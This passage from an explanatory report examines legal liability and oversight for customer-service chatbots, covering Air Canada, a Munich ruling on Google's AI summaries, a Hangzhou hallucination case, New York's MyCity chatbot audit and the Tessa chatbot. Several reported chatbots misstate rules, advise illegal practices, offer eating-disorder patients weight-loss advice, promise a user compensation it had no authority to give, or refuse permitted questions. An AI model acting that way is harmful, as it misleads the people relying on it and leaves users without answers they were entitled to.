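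The airline also presented a weak defence. It relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but did not give the tribunal a copy of those terms. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and the decision mentions no evidence of how the airline checked its chatbot. Rivers therefore did not have to decide whether a clear contract term would have protected the airline, or how much checking is enough. A company that submitted its terms and test records would have more to argue.

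A clearer example of a generative system's error came in April 2025, when Cursor's support chatbot, "Sam", invented a login policy. PYMNTS reports that the policy limited each subscription to one device, but mentions no lawsuit. Under Rivers's reasoning, a customer who had bought a second subscription because of Sam's email could probably have claimed its price. A customer who had cancelled in anger would have had little or nothing to claim, although Cursor would still have lost the customer.

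### Reasonable care when different teams keep the page and the chatbot

The decision does not record who at Air Canada managed the bereavement page or who managed the chatbot. If a fares team wrote the page and a digital team ran the chatbot, the fares team could have said that its page was correct, and the digital team could have said that nobody had told it the rule. Neither answer would have helped the airline, because the company as a whole owes the duty of care and Moffatt did not have to show which department had failed. The correct page may even have weakened the defence, since it showed that the airline knew the right rule while its chatbot gave customers a different one.

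Reasonable care would probably require the person who keeps a policy page to state the rule and its exceptions clearly, keep a list of the other places where the rule appears, and tell whoever runs those places before the rule changes. Whoever keeps the chatbot would need to compare its answers with the page each time the chatbot or the page changes. The test questions should be worded the way customers would ask them. "My grandmother died and I've already flown, can I still claim?" would have been a better test of Air Canada's chatbot than "What is the bereavement policy?"

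Nobody reads a generative chatbot's answers before customers do, so a company has to take care by testing the chatbot, sampling its answers and acting on complaints. According to Legal 500, it is unsettled how much oversight of a generative chatbot is "reasonable" and how often a company should test and audit its answers. Courts will probably expect more where checking is easy. A shop may have only thirty or forty rules about returns, deliveries and refunds, and it would find it hard to defend never having tested its chatbot on them. It would have a better excuse for a wrong answer to an unusual question that testers were unlikely to ask.

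Negligence law does not make a company pay for every mistake, so a company that tested its chatbot weekly might defeat a claim over a rare error. It would need the business owner's record of the test questions and results, and the IT owner's log of what the chatbot retrieved and generated. These records can also hurt the company by showing that it knew about an error. After an Air Canada employee acknowledged the chatbot's misleading words in February 2023, any customer who got the same answer would have had a stronger claim than Moffatt.

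### Munich: Google's summaries as Google's own statements

In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich held Google responsible for false statements about a third party in AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine generates alongside links. In January 2026, someone searched for a publishing house's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, changes of name and ignored letters. The court found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious firm named in the summary. On 28 May it granted the publisher and its subsidiary an interim injunction covering most of the statements they had complained about.

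In Germany, a company can demand that anyone damaging its reputation with false statements stop, even if that party is not at fault. Search engines that only make other people's pages findable are normally partly exempt and have to act only once someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The court decided that this exemption did not cover Google's AI summary, because the summary had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. It could also have checked the summary against the pages underneath.

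Google replied that users could see the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable even when the article would correct the reader's impression. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Rivers had made a similar point when he asked why customers should have to check one part of Air Canada's website against another.

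Google's handling of the complaint also counted against it. The publisher's lawyers emailed a complaint on 2 February and got a reply the same day saying that the address could not process it. They resent it through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court did not decide whether the duty to check begins only when someone complains, because the publisher had complained and Google had still not compared the summary with its sources. A shop can make the same mistake if its IT help desk marks complaints about its chatbot as resolved because the chatbot is running normally.

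*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability as unusual. The ruling may not last. Google has said it intends to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026), and Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the legal debate in Germany as still emerging. The ruling also applies only partly to a shop. If the shop's chatbot blamed a late kettle on a named courier and claimed that the courier cheats its customers, the courier could seek a similar injunction. The shop would have introduced the chatbot, as Google introduced its summaries, but it would have much less influence over a supplier's model.

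### Hangzhou: a promise that did not bind the provider

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a case about a general-purpose AI app. The newspaper article *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* ("AI gave false information: is anyone liable?", 2026) reports that a user surnamed Liang asked the app about a vocational college in Yunnan in June 2025. Some of the answer was wrong. When Liang objected, the app generated replies that defended the answer, promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there the following month.

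The court dismissed his claim in January 2026, according to Mondaq, or in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The judges held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding declaration, and that its promise did not express the company's intention. They also classified the app as a service rather than a product, which meant he had to prove fault. Chinese law can hold the maker of a defective product liable without fault. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, this was the first Chinese ruling that a developer was not liable for an AI hallucination.

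According to Mondaq, courts generally presume that a provider is at fault if its AI system generates clearly illegal content. Providers must also warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with stronger warnings on subjects such as health and law. They must take reasonable measures to make answers accurate but don't have to guarantee accuracy. The court found the app's developer not at fault because it had warned its users and applied measures common in the industry. It also found no harm to Liang, and neither side appealed.

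| | Moffatt | Munich | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the system | An airline, on its own website | A search engine company | The developer of a general-purpose app |
| What the system got wrong | The airline's own refund rule | Another company's business practices | Facts about a college unconnected with the developer |
| Who complained | A customer who had paid too much | The company the summary described | A user who had noticed the error |
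| Legal ground | Negligent misrepresentation | Protection of a company's reputation, with no need to prove fault | Fault-based liability for a service |
| Result | Damages, interest and fees | Interim injunction | Claim dismissed |

Differences in the facts help explain these outcomes. Air Canada wrote its own refund rule and could have quickly checked the chatbot's answer against it, whereas the app's developer could not verify the details of every college in China. Moffatt spent money because of the error, while Liang discovered the error and could not show a loss. A shop whose chatbot misstates the shop's own returns period is much closer to the airline's position. A warning under the chat window that AI can make mistakes would probably protect the shop less than a similar warning protected the Chinese developer.

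Rivers also did not hold that the chatbot's promise bound Air Canada. He awarded compensation for careless information, so a customer who can't enforce a chatbot's offer as a contract might still succeed in negligence. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts should go further and use apparent authority, the rule that an agent's deal binds a company if the company's own conduct led the customer to believe that the agent could make it. Its example is a Reddit post from February 2026 by someone whose AI chat assistant had offered 80% off to a customer, who then placed an order for more than £8,000. Nobody seems to have verified the post. It also isn't clear that software can be an agent, because it is not a legal person.

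Even where the rule applies, the customer's belief must be reasonable. Many customers would believe they had 90 days to claim a refund, but one who had spent an hour coaxing an 80% discount out of a chatbot would have a weaker case. A company can avoid the argument by enforcing a maximum discount at checkout.

### Laws that stop companies blaming the AI

California and Utah have passed laws against the kind of defence that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46. In a civil case, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule covers both a shop that uses a chatbot and the supplier that developed it.

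The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) cited Air Canada as an example of a defendant attempting the defence that the law now blocks, and acknowledged that there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with it. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might also stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Senators then amended the bill in September 2025. The final text expressly allows other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was partly at fault.

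A shop in California therefore can't argue that its chatbot acted on its own. It can still argue that the customer never read the answer, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the supplier's faulty update was partly to blame. Companies now know that chatbots state false rules, so arguing that nobody could have foreseen an answer will probably work only if the answer was very unusual. The customer still has to prove every part of the claim.

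Utah's rule is narrower. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a company accused of breaking a consumer law that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. An earlier version took effect in May 2024. The current definition of generative AI covers only systems that simulate conversation and generate unscripted output with little or no human oversight. If Air Canada's chatbot returned prewritten answers, it would fall outside the definition, though ordinary consumer law would still apply.

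Utah also requires a company to tell customers they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask, and can fine it up to $2,500 for each failure. The state can't enforce this rule against a company that displays a clear notice at the start of the conversation and throughout it, but the notice doesn't excuse a false statement about refunds, such as an invented policy.

### When a supplier can be made to pay

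A company can shift some of the cost to its supplier through an indemnity, a contract clause in which the supplier promises to cover certain losses of the company. The customer has not signed that contract, so the clause cannot reduce what the company owes the customer. The company usually pays the customer first and then asks the supplier for the money.

Whether the shop can recover anything from the supplier depends on the contract's wording and the cause of the error. An indemnity that covers only copyright claims would not cover a misstated returns period. The contract may also cap what the supplier has to pay. If the faulty update described earlier gave 210 customers wrong answers over a weekend and each had a valid claim for £40, the shop would owe £8,400. With a £2,000 cap, it would bear £6,400 of that itself, even if the supplier accepted full blame. If the error came from an outdated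 page that the shop's own staff had left in the knowledge base, the supplier would probably refuse to pay anything.

Both owners should therefore help set the terms of the contract. The business owner knows which wrong answers would be expensive, and the IT owner knows which parts the supplier can change without asking and which logs would prove such a change. Legal 500 recommends contractual protection from AI providers but lists responsibility for third-party suppliers as unsettled. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) expect the company that builds a model and the company that deploys it to divide the risk by contract, since both are likely to be corporations able to negotiate. That seems optimistic for a small shop accepting a large supplier's standard terms.

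Businesses can also spread the cost through insurance. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London launched cover in May 2025, through a startup called Armilla, for businesses facing court claims from customers or others harmed by a badly performing AI product. Like an indemnity, insurance changes who finally bears the loss but not the customer's claim against the company.

But the law on sharing fault can affect the customer's claim. Nguyen and colleagues explain two American rules for cases with several defendants. Suppose a customer loses $1,000 and the court finds the shop 60% at fault and the supplier 40%. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $1,000 from the shop, which must then seek $400 from the supplier. Under proportionate liability, the shop owes only $600, and the customer has to claim the other $400 from the supplier. In certain discrimination cases,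 a new Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

### What mock jurors do when they blame the AI

In larger American cases a jury may have to decide these percentages, and some jurors would like to put part of the blame on the software. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that share when the law does not let jurors blame software. They recruited 199 people in the United States online and gave each two of four short scenarios about a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI system. The researchers then told them an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

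About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one scenario. In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI (73%), participants later moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user instead of giving all of it to the deployer. That figure includes cases where participants only scaled up everyone's share in proportion. A stricter measure counts only shifts beyond proportional scaling. By that measure, blame moved from the deployer's side to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

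Three participants initially divided responsibility for the leaked manuscript in the same way, giving the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One later moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, for a total of 55%. Another reduced the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. Under proportionate liability for a $100,000 loss, the deployer would owe $55,000 under the first revised allocation and $30,000 under the second.

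In the last phase, the researchers taught participants how the law converts fault into money and let them watch the amounts change on a calculator. Two thirds learned a rule with a threshold, where a small change in fault could leave the victim with nothing or make one defendant liable for everything. Very few of them moved their findings across the threshold to help the victim. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold, and one of those went against the victim.

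The study does not show how a real jury would treat a retailer. No scenario involved customer service, and participants neither heard lawyers nor discussed the case with one another. The California law stops a company from arguing that the AI acted alone, but the study suggests that a juror could still think so and shift part of the AI's share of the blame to someone else. The victim and the user were different people in the study, but a customer dealing with a chatbot is usually both, so blame shifted to either would reduce the customer's compensation. A juror might decide that Moffatt should have followed the link. However, small disputes like Moffatt's rarely reach a jury, and Rivers decided that case alone on written evidence.

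### When a manager could be personally liable

Moffatt, Liang and the Munich publisher all brought their cases against companies. An employee can be liable for their own wrongdoing alongside the employer, but customers usually sue the company because it has more money and made the sale. A manager is not normally personally liable for a careless statement just because their department made it. In Williams v Natural Life Health Foods (1998), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held that a managing director was not liable for his company's negligent financial forecasts because he had not personally assumed responsibility towards the people who relied on them. A head of customer service who has never communicated with the customer is even further from having assumed that responsibility.

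The risk would be greater for a manager who knew that the chatbot was denying valid refunds and left it running because it reduced refund costs. That could amount to deliberate deception, for which courts can hold an individual liable as well as the company. Some rules also apply directly to individuals. Utah requires people in licensed occupations to tell clients when they are using generative AI for high-risk interactions, such as those involving health data. In some countries, bank supervisors can hold named managers accountable for the services those managers run.

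If Google breaches the Munich injunction, the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach or detention of up to six months, which members of the company's management would serve. At a shop under a similar order, the directors would face detention, but the people able to block the forbidden answer would be the head of customer service and the on-call engineer. The directors would therefore have a strong personal interest in knowing who can block it outside working hours.

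Naming someone as business owner in an internal document does not by itself make that person liable to customers. The document may help show who received the first complaint and how long the chatbot kept giving the same answer, and a claimant's lawyers could use that evidence against the company.

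## New York City's MyCity chatbot, run and reviewed by the technology office

From October 2023 until early February 2026, New York City's website offered business owners a generative AI chatbot that answered questions about city rules. In March 2024 journalists found that some of its answers would lead owners to break the law, but the city kept it online for another 22 months. The city's technology office built the chatbot, ran it and reviewed its answers, while the agency that works with small businesses helped launch it. Council hearings and an audit record in unusual detail who knew about the errors and what they did about them.

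### Who built the chatbot and who promoted it

The Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which is in charge of the city's IT, developed the chatbot as part of MyCity, which was planned as a single website for all city services. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025), OTI used about 50 vendors for MyCity and had spent more than $100 million on it by October 2025. The chatbot was a small part of that spending, and its foundations cost $600,000, according to an ABC report cited by Entrepreneur. Microsoft supplied the AI through its Azure cloud service.

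Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told the City Council in September 2024 that people at OTI led and oversaw the chatbot's concept and helped to build it, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), a transcript of part of the hearing. In another part, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024), he said that OTI's team maintained the chatbot, paid for the supplier's licences and collected data on the accuracy of its answers.

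The natural business owner was the Department of Small Business Services (SBS), which helps people open and run businesses. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (2022) had already made the SBS commissioner responsible for an online portal for small businesses, in coordination with the city's IT commissioner. The SBS commissioner had to review the portal's effectiveness by January 2025 and every three years after that, and survey small businesses as part of the review. From February 2025, the SBS commissioner had to report each year on questions and complaints about the portal. The law doesn't mention a chatbot, but the chatbot was on the site that the city presented as the new portal.

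The law required SBS to carry out a review every three years, an interval better suited to a set of web pages than to a chatbot. It also required other agencies to tell SBS within 30 days when a relevant rule changed. SBS then had 30 days to update a written guide for businesses, but had no similar deadline for updating the portal.

On 16 October 2023, Mayor Eric Adams and the SBS commissioner, Kevin Kim, launched the new site and its chatbot. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023), Kim demonstrates the chatbot by asking how to start a restaurant and calls it "your new executive assistant". Adams says the city has limited the chatbot to information the city knows to be accurate, so that people get the right answers. As the first section showed, a chatbot can give a wrong answer even when its documents are accurate.

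The city released its plan for responsible AI the same day. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023) announces a planned framework for agencies to evaluate AI tools and their risks, so the chatbot went public before the city had finished the rules for judging it. OTI was also responsible for those rules. In a follow-up to a 2023 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that OTI still had not completed requirements for approving AI tools or monitoring their accuracy, according to Smart Cities Dive.

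A year after the launch, it still wasn't clear who the chatbot's business owner was. In an exchange recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024), Alex Foard of OTI could not tell the Council what testing had taken place before launch, saying he was "not the business owner of that particular tool". Asked whether the chatbot was effective, he said that was for its business owners, "the ones who are using it", to judge. He didn't name them, and offered to take the questions back to his colleagues at OTI.

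### The tests of March 2024

The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*, published on 29 March 2024 with the local newsrooms THE CITY and Documented, reported how the chatbot answered journalists' questions about well-established rules.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though an employer can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
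| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law passed in 2020 |
| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |

Ten members of The Markup's staff separately asked the question about government rent vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had been right half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers would have been about one in a thousand. One reporter got the correct answer at another point, so the error wasn't constant, but a tester checking the city's housing rules would probably have found it on the first attempt.

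These tests don't show how often the chatbot was wrong, because the journalists chose subjects on which a wrong answer could do serious harm, and most real questions may have been easier. But the city had advertised the chatbot as a source on complying with regulations and avoiding fines, so these questions were well within its purpose. The journalists acknowledged that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false information.

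Andrew Rigie, who heads an association of restaurants and bars, told The Markup that a business owner had already alerted him to the chatbot's errors. The chatbot's page had a feedback form, but this owner went to a trade association. Rosalind Black, housing director at Legal Services NYC, tested the chatbot after hearing from the journalists and found that its answers also allowed locking out tenants. She argued that the city should take the chatbot down if it could not run it responsibly and accurately.

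The city never publicly explained the cause. According to the chatbot's page, it used information published by SBS, so the fault could have been an SBS page that was missing or out of date, a search that failed to find the right page, or a model that didn't use what the search had found. A week after the article, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (Allen, 2024) reported that the chatbot still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, although it had risen to $16 for 2024. Either an old page or a model trained on older text could explain that error. Neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered Allen's questions about the cause.

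### Adams keeps it online

On 2 April, four days after the article, Adams told reporters that the chatbot would stay online. He admitted that it was "wrong in some areas" but argued that the city had to use new technology in the real world to find its faults. He said that only fearful people would run away from it altogether (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*).

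Adams had a point, since real users ask things that no tester would think of. But the rules on tips and vouchers were not obscure, and a city lawyer could have checked the chatbot's answers on them before launch. Its users had also not agreed to help with an experiment. The city had called the chatbot a pilot, but had promised them "trusted information". The city could also have kept the chatbot running but blocked questions about housing and employment while OTI worked on them.

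Instead the city changed the warnings. The page had carried a small note that the chatbot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, the new text described it more prominently as a beta product (still under test) and told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The chatbot contradicted this warning when a journalist asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice and it answered yes.

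Warnings like this leave users to check the answers themselves. At the launch, Kim had told business owners they would no longer need to go from page to page looking for information, but the new notice sent them back to those pages. Rigie told Allen that if he had to ask his lawyers whether an answer was correct, "it defeats the purpose".

OTI tried to repair the chatbot. It said in early April 2024 that it expected to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as soon as the following week, and that summer it replaced the model, GPT-3.5, with the newer GPT-4. Fraser told the Council that OTI had also searched its records for every time someone had asked one of the questions in the press reports, and had found few cases beyond those reported. The search was a sensible way to estimate how many people had seen those errors, but it wouldn't catch wrong answers on subjects the journalists hadn't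 tried, and it could easily miss people who worded the same questions differently. Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said at the same hearing that users had still been getting inaccurate answers to basic business questions the previous week.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law* reports that the city also appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. Fraser described controls that showed users a notice when a question fell outside the chatbot's purpose. These limits probably prevented some false answers, but they may also have made the chatbot refuse questions it should have answered, which auditors found it doing by 2025. OTI had widened the chatbot's purpose in March 2025 to cover general city services, using articles from 311, the city's information service.

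### What the auditors found

The City Comptroller's office, which audits city agencies, published its report on MyCity on 30 December 2025. Its auditors read OTI's records for July and August 2025 and tried the chatbot. When they asked whether a restaurant could dispose of its trash five feet from its property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information on that, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed but worked when reworded to "5 year old kid". The auditors worried that people with learning disabilities or with English as a second language would be at a disadvantage.

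OTI was already reviewing the chatbot every week. In one weekly report, it looked at 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found 23 unanswered, including how to apply for childcare and who the mayor was. OTI's reports also listed high- and medium-priority problems to fix.

OTI's reviewers also missed inconsistent responses. Their August report recorded none, although the auditors found some just by repeating a question. A reviewer who reads each logged answer once will seldom notice this fault, because each answer may look acceptable on its own. To find it, somebody has to ask the same question several times. The auditors therefore recommended structured testing for inaccurate and inconsistent answers. OTI replied that it already did such testing, but the only record it included was a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which had too little detail for the auditors to assess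 the testing.

The weekly reviews also seem to have led only to repairs. In its reply of 19 December, which the New York City Comptroller published with the audit, OTI said it might adjust the chatbot's content and behaviour in response to high-priority issues. It did not mention a level of error at which it would restrict or stop the chatbot. OTI officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing, so the trial had no point at which anyone had to decide whether it had succeeded.

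### One chatbot, several accuracy rates

OTI also claimed in its reply that the chatbot's answers were consistently more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that OTI had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts recorded rather than questions asked. Using questions asked, they calculated rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. They added that OTI's rate did not include responses that its reviewers had marked as having "room for improvement".

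Users asked just over 2,200 questions in the two months, or about 250 a week. Suppose that in one week they ask 250 questions, OTI's records contain 235 of them with their answers, and reviewers judge 213 of those answers accurate, 12 in need of improvement and 10 wrong.

| The 213 accurate answers as a share of | Accuracy rate |
|---|---|
| All 250 questions asked | 85.2% |
| The 235 recorded answers | 90.6% |
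| The 223 recorded answers that reviewers judged either accurate or wrong | 95.5% |

Every row uses the same chatbot answers. The auditors don't explain whether OTI excluded the "room for improvement" answers from the total, as in the last row, or kept them in the total without counting them as accurate. Excluding them gives a higher accuracy rate.

The auditors' method is also biased, because dividing by all the questions asked counts every question without a recorded answer as a failure. Some of those questions may have received accurate answers that OTI's system failed to save. In the invented week, if all 15 unrecorded answers had been accurate, the true rate would be 91.2%. The auditors don't explain why the two counts differed, so their range is best read as the lowest rate consistent with OTI's own judgements.

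The right total depends on what the reader wants to know. A business owner wants to know how likely they are to get a correct answer, so refusals and lost answers should count against the chatbot. An editor who wants to know how often the chatbot's statements are false should leave refusals out. OTI could have published both figures with a sentence explaining each. Either figure would still have counted a wrong answer about rubbish collection the same as a wrong answer about taking workers' tips, which could get an employer into legal trouble. OTI's staff also decided which answers were accurate, and OTI didn't describe in its reply what they checked the answers against.

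### Why 70 ratings settle very little

The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, 70 people clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 50 of them (71%) gave a negative rating. The auditors took this to show very high dissatisfaction. OTI put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. Both figures seem to come from much the same clicks, since 50 negative ratings would be about 2.3% of 2,200 responses.

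OTI's figure is right only if everyone who didn't click was satisfied, as the auditors pointed out. But the auditors' figure covers only people who chose to click, and they may not be typical. About 97% of questions got no rating. Judging by the ratings alone, the share of answers that disappointed users could be anywhere from 2.3%, if every silent user was happy, to 99.1%, if none was.

A moderate difference in people's willingness to rate answers could produce the auditors' figure. Suppose that 30% of the 2,200 answers, or 660, left the user dissatisfied. If about one in 13 dissatisfied users and one in 77 satisfied users rated the answer, there would be 50 negative ratings and 20 positive ones. Dissatisfied people tend to complain more readily than satisfied people give praise, but nobody measured the difference in New York.

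The ratings also measure satisfaction, not accuracy. An employer who reads that he can keep part of his workers' tips may well click thumbs up, and a correct answer that a permit will take months could get a thumbs down. Ratings are still useful for finding errors. Someone at OTI could have read all 50 negative cases in a day, checked each answer against the rules and found out which subjects the chatbot was getting wrong. To estimate an accuracy rate, OTI needed people who knew the rules to check a random sample of conversations, as in the earlier example of a shop reading fifty chats.

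OTI accused the auditors of relying on isolated examples and exaggerating how far the chatbot fell short of perfection. The first criticism was partly right. The auditors' few test questions could show that the chatbot was inconsistent but not how often, and the auditors acknowledged that their results could not be generalized to all of its answers. But OTI had the full records and could have settled the matter by having another agency check a random sample of them.

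OTI disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations, most of which concerned parts of MyCity other than the chatbot. The New York City Comptroller adds in a summary sheet that OTI chose not to implement any changes. The auditors could publish their criticism but could not make OTI act on it.

### A new mayor closes it

Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams in January 2026 and soon had to explain how he would deal with a $12 billion budget gap. His spokesperson told The Markup that a member of his transition team had seen its reporting with THE CITY and suggested to him that cutting the chatbot could save money. At a press conference, Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. According to Futurism, a notice in its place said the beta test had ended and directed visitors to the city's main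 website.

The saving was about 0.004% of the gap, and Mamdani said it would not close the gap. It isn't clear whether his figure was a yearly cost or roughly what the city had paid to build the chatbot. If it was yearly, each question cost about $38 at the rate of use in summer 2025. A manager responsible for the chatbot's results could have calculated this at any time and compared it with the cost of a phone call to a person who knew the rules.

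The change of mayor explains the timing of the closure better than any measured change in the chatbot's performance. The audit had appeared a few weeks earlier, but the spokesperson credited the press reports, and the main ones were almost two years old. Mamdani had not launched the chatbot, so he could present closing it as ending someone else's waste.

Closing the chatbot was also easy, because business owners could still get the information, if less conveniently, from 311 and the web pages behind the chatbot. The city could have closed it in April 2024. At about 1,100 questions a month, the chatbot would have received roughly 24,000 in the 22 months between the first press report and the closure. If 5% of them did not get an accurate answer, as OTI's figures imply, that would be 1,200 questions. At the auditors' lowest rate for August, it would be about 3,600. Some of these would have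 been harmless refusals, and both rates come from 2025, after OTI had replaced the model.

### Whether a business owner would have acted sooner

If SBS had owned the chatbot, with a written duty to review it and the right to stop it, it would probably have found the errors sooner. Its staff deal with business owners every day, and restaurants had noticed the false answers before the journalists published. Other agencies also notified SBS of rule changes, and it could have turned each notice into a test question. Staff could have tested thirty questions about tips, cash, wages and leases in an afternoon.

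SBS could not have checked all the answers alone, though. Its job is to help businesses, but many of the rules the chatbot got wrong protect workers, tenants and customers, and other parts of government administer them. The law on the portal required the SBS commissioner to consult six other city commissioners and the head of any other agency with requirements for small businesses. A competent review would have needed someone from each of these agencies to approve the answers on its subject, as a shop's returns department would approve answers about returns.

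SBS might still have hesitated to act after finding the errors. Kim had introduced the chatbot on stage, and in March 2024, the month of the journalists' report, he told a panel that it had "garnered trust". He mentioned the Air Canada case and said that government must not lose people's trust in that way even once. He evidently understood the risk, but nothing he said suggests that he knew it had already materialised. At the same event, Rakesh Malhotra of Nuvalence, which worked on the chatbot with Kim's office, praised Kim and his team for always asking "How do we get to yes?" and not using concerns to slow things down. That attitude helps a team launch a service, but it also makes the service harder to withdraw.

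Kim also answered to the mayor. After Adams told reporters that only the fearful would give up on the chatbot, an SBS commissioner who ordered a shutdown would have publicly contradicted him. Blocking a few subjects would have been much easier, because SBS could have called it maintenance. A business owner at SBS might therefore have blocked housing and employment questions by the winter of 2023, and prevented the worst answers, without closing the chatbot any earlier than Mamdani did.

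SBS would have had a better chance of closing the chatbot if the city had agreed on the conditions for closing it before anyone praised it in public. For example, Adams, Kim and Fraser could have announced a six-month pilot that would end unless the chatbot passed a test set by the agencies whose rules it explained. The six months would have run out in mid-April 2024, about two weeks after the journalists' report. To keep the chatbot running, Adams would then have had to sign a renewal just after saying it was wrong in some areas.

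## Tessa, DPD and Drift: three chatbots taken offline

New York kept its chatbot online for 22 months after its errors became public. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the parcel firm DPD and the software company Salesloft acted much faster once they knew about their problems, but those problems were harder to detect. At NEDA and DPD, a technical change seems to have altered what the chatbot told the public, and outsiders exposed the problem. At Salesloft, an intruder stole the chatbot's access credentials and copied other companies' data while the chatbot's conversations looked normal.

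### Tessa: an upgrade the charity says it never approved

Tessa was a chatbot on NEDA's website for people at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers at Washington University, Stanford and other universities built it and wrote its answers in advance. They tested it in a clinical trial and considered it effective after checking on users six months later, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). A company called Cass ran the software for NEDA for free.

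In 2022 Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called this a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature" and said NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA and that it would not have approved. The press accounts don't quote the contract. Both could be right, since a contract can let a supplier upgrade its software without explaining each upgrade.

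| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | NEDA puts Tessa on its website |
| Later in 2022 | Cass adds generative AI |
| October 2022 | NEDA passes on a complaint that Tessa recommends "healthy" snacks |
| Early 2023 | NEDA reports another bad answer, this time a generated one, according to Rauws |
| 24 May 2023 | A radio report on the closure of NEDA's helpline draws attention to Tessa |
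| 29 May 2023 | Sharon Maxwell, a consultant on eating disorders, publishes weight-loss advice she got from Tessa |
| 30 May 2023 | NEDA announces that it has taken Tessa down |

NEDA had some warning. Rauws said the snack advice was pre-written, though the researchers denied writing it. The early 2023 report matters more, because it would mean that someone at NEDA saw a generated answer months before the shutdown and treated it as a single mistake to correct. Thompson said she didn't know which incident Rauws meant.

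Maxwell asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reported that Tessa went on to recommend losing one to two pounds a week, counting calories and weighing herself daily. Doctors consider that rate of weight loss generally safe for people who need to lose weight, but the advice can be dangerous for someone with anorexia. According to The Daily Dot, NEDA's vice president for communications first called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie". NEDA withdrew Tessa less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

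The published accounts don't show who at NEDA gave the order, or whether NEDA removed the chat from its site or Cass switched it off. They also differ on the timing. NEDA announced the withdrawal on a Tuesday, but told Cheddar in a statement that Tessa had come down over the weekend.

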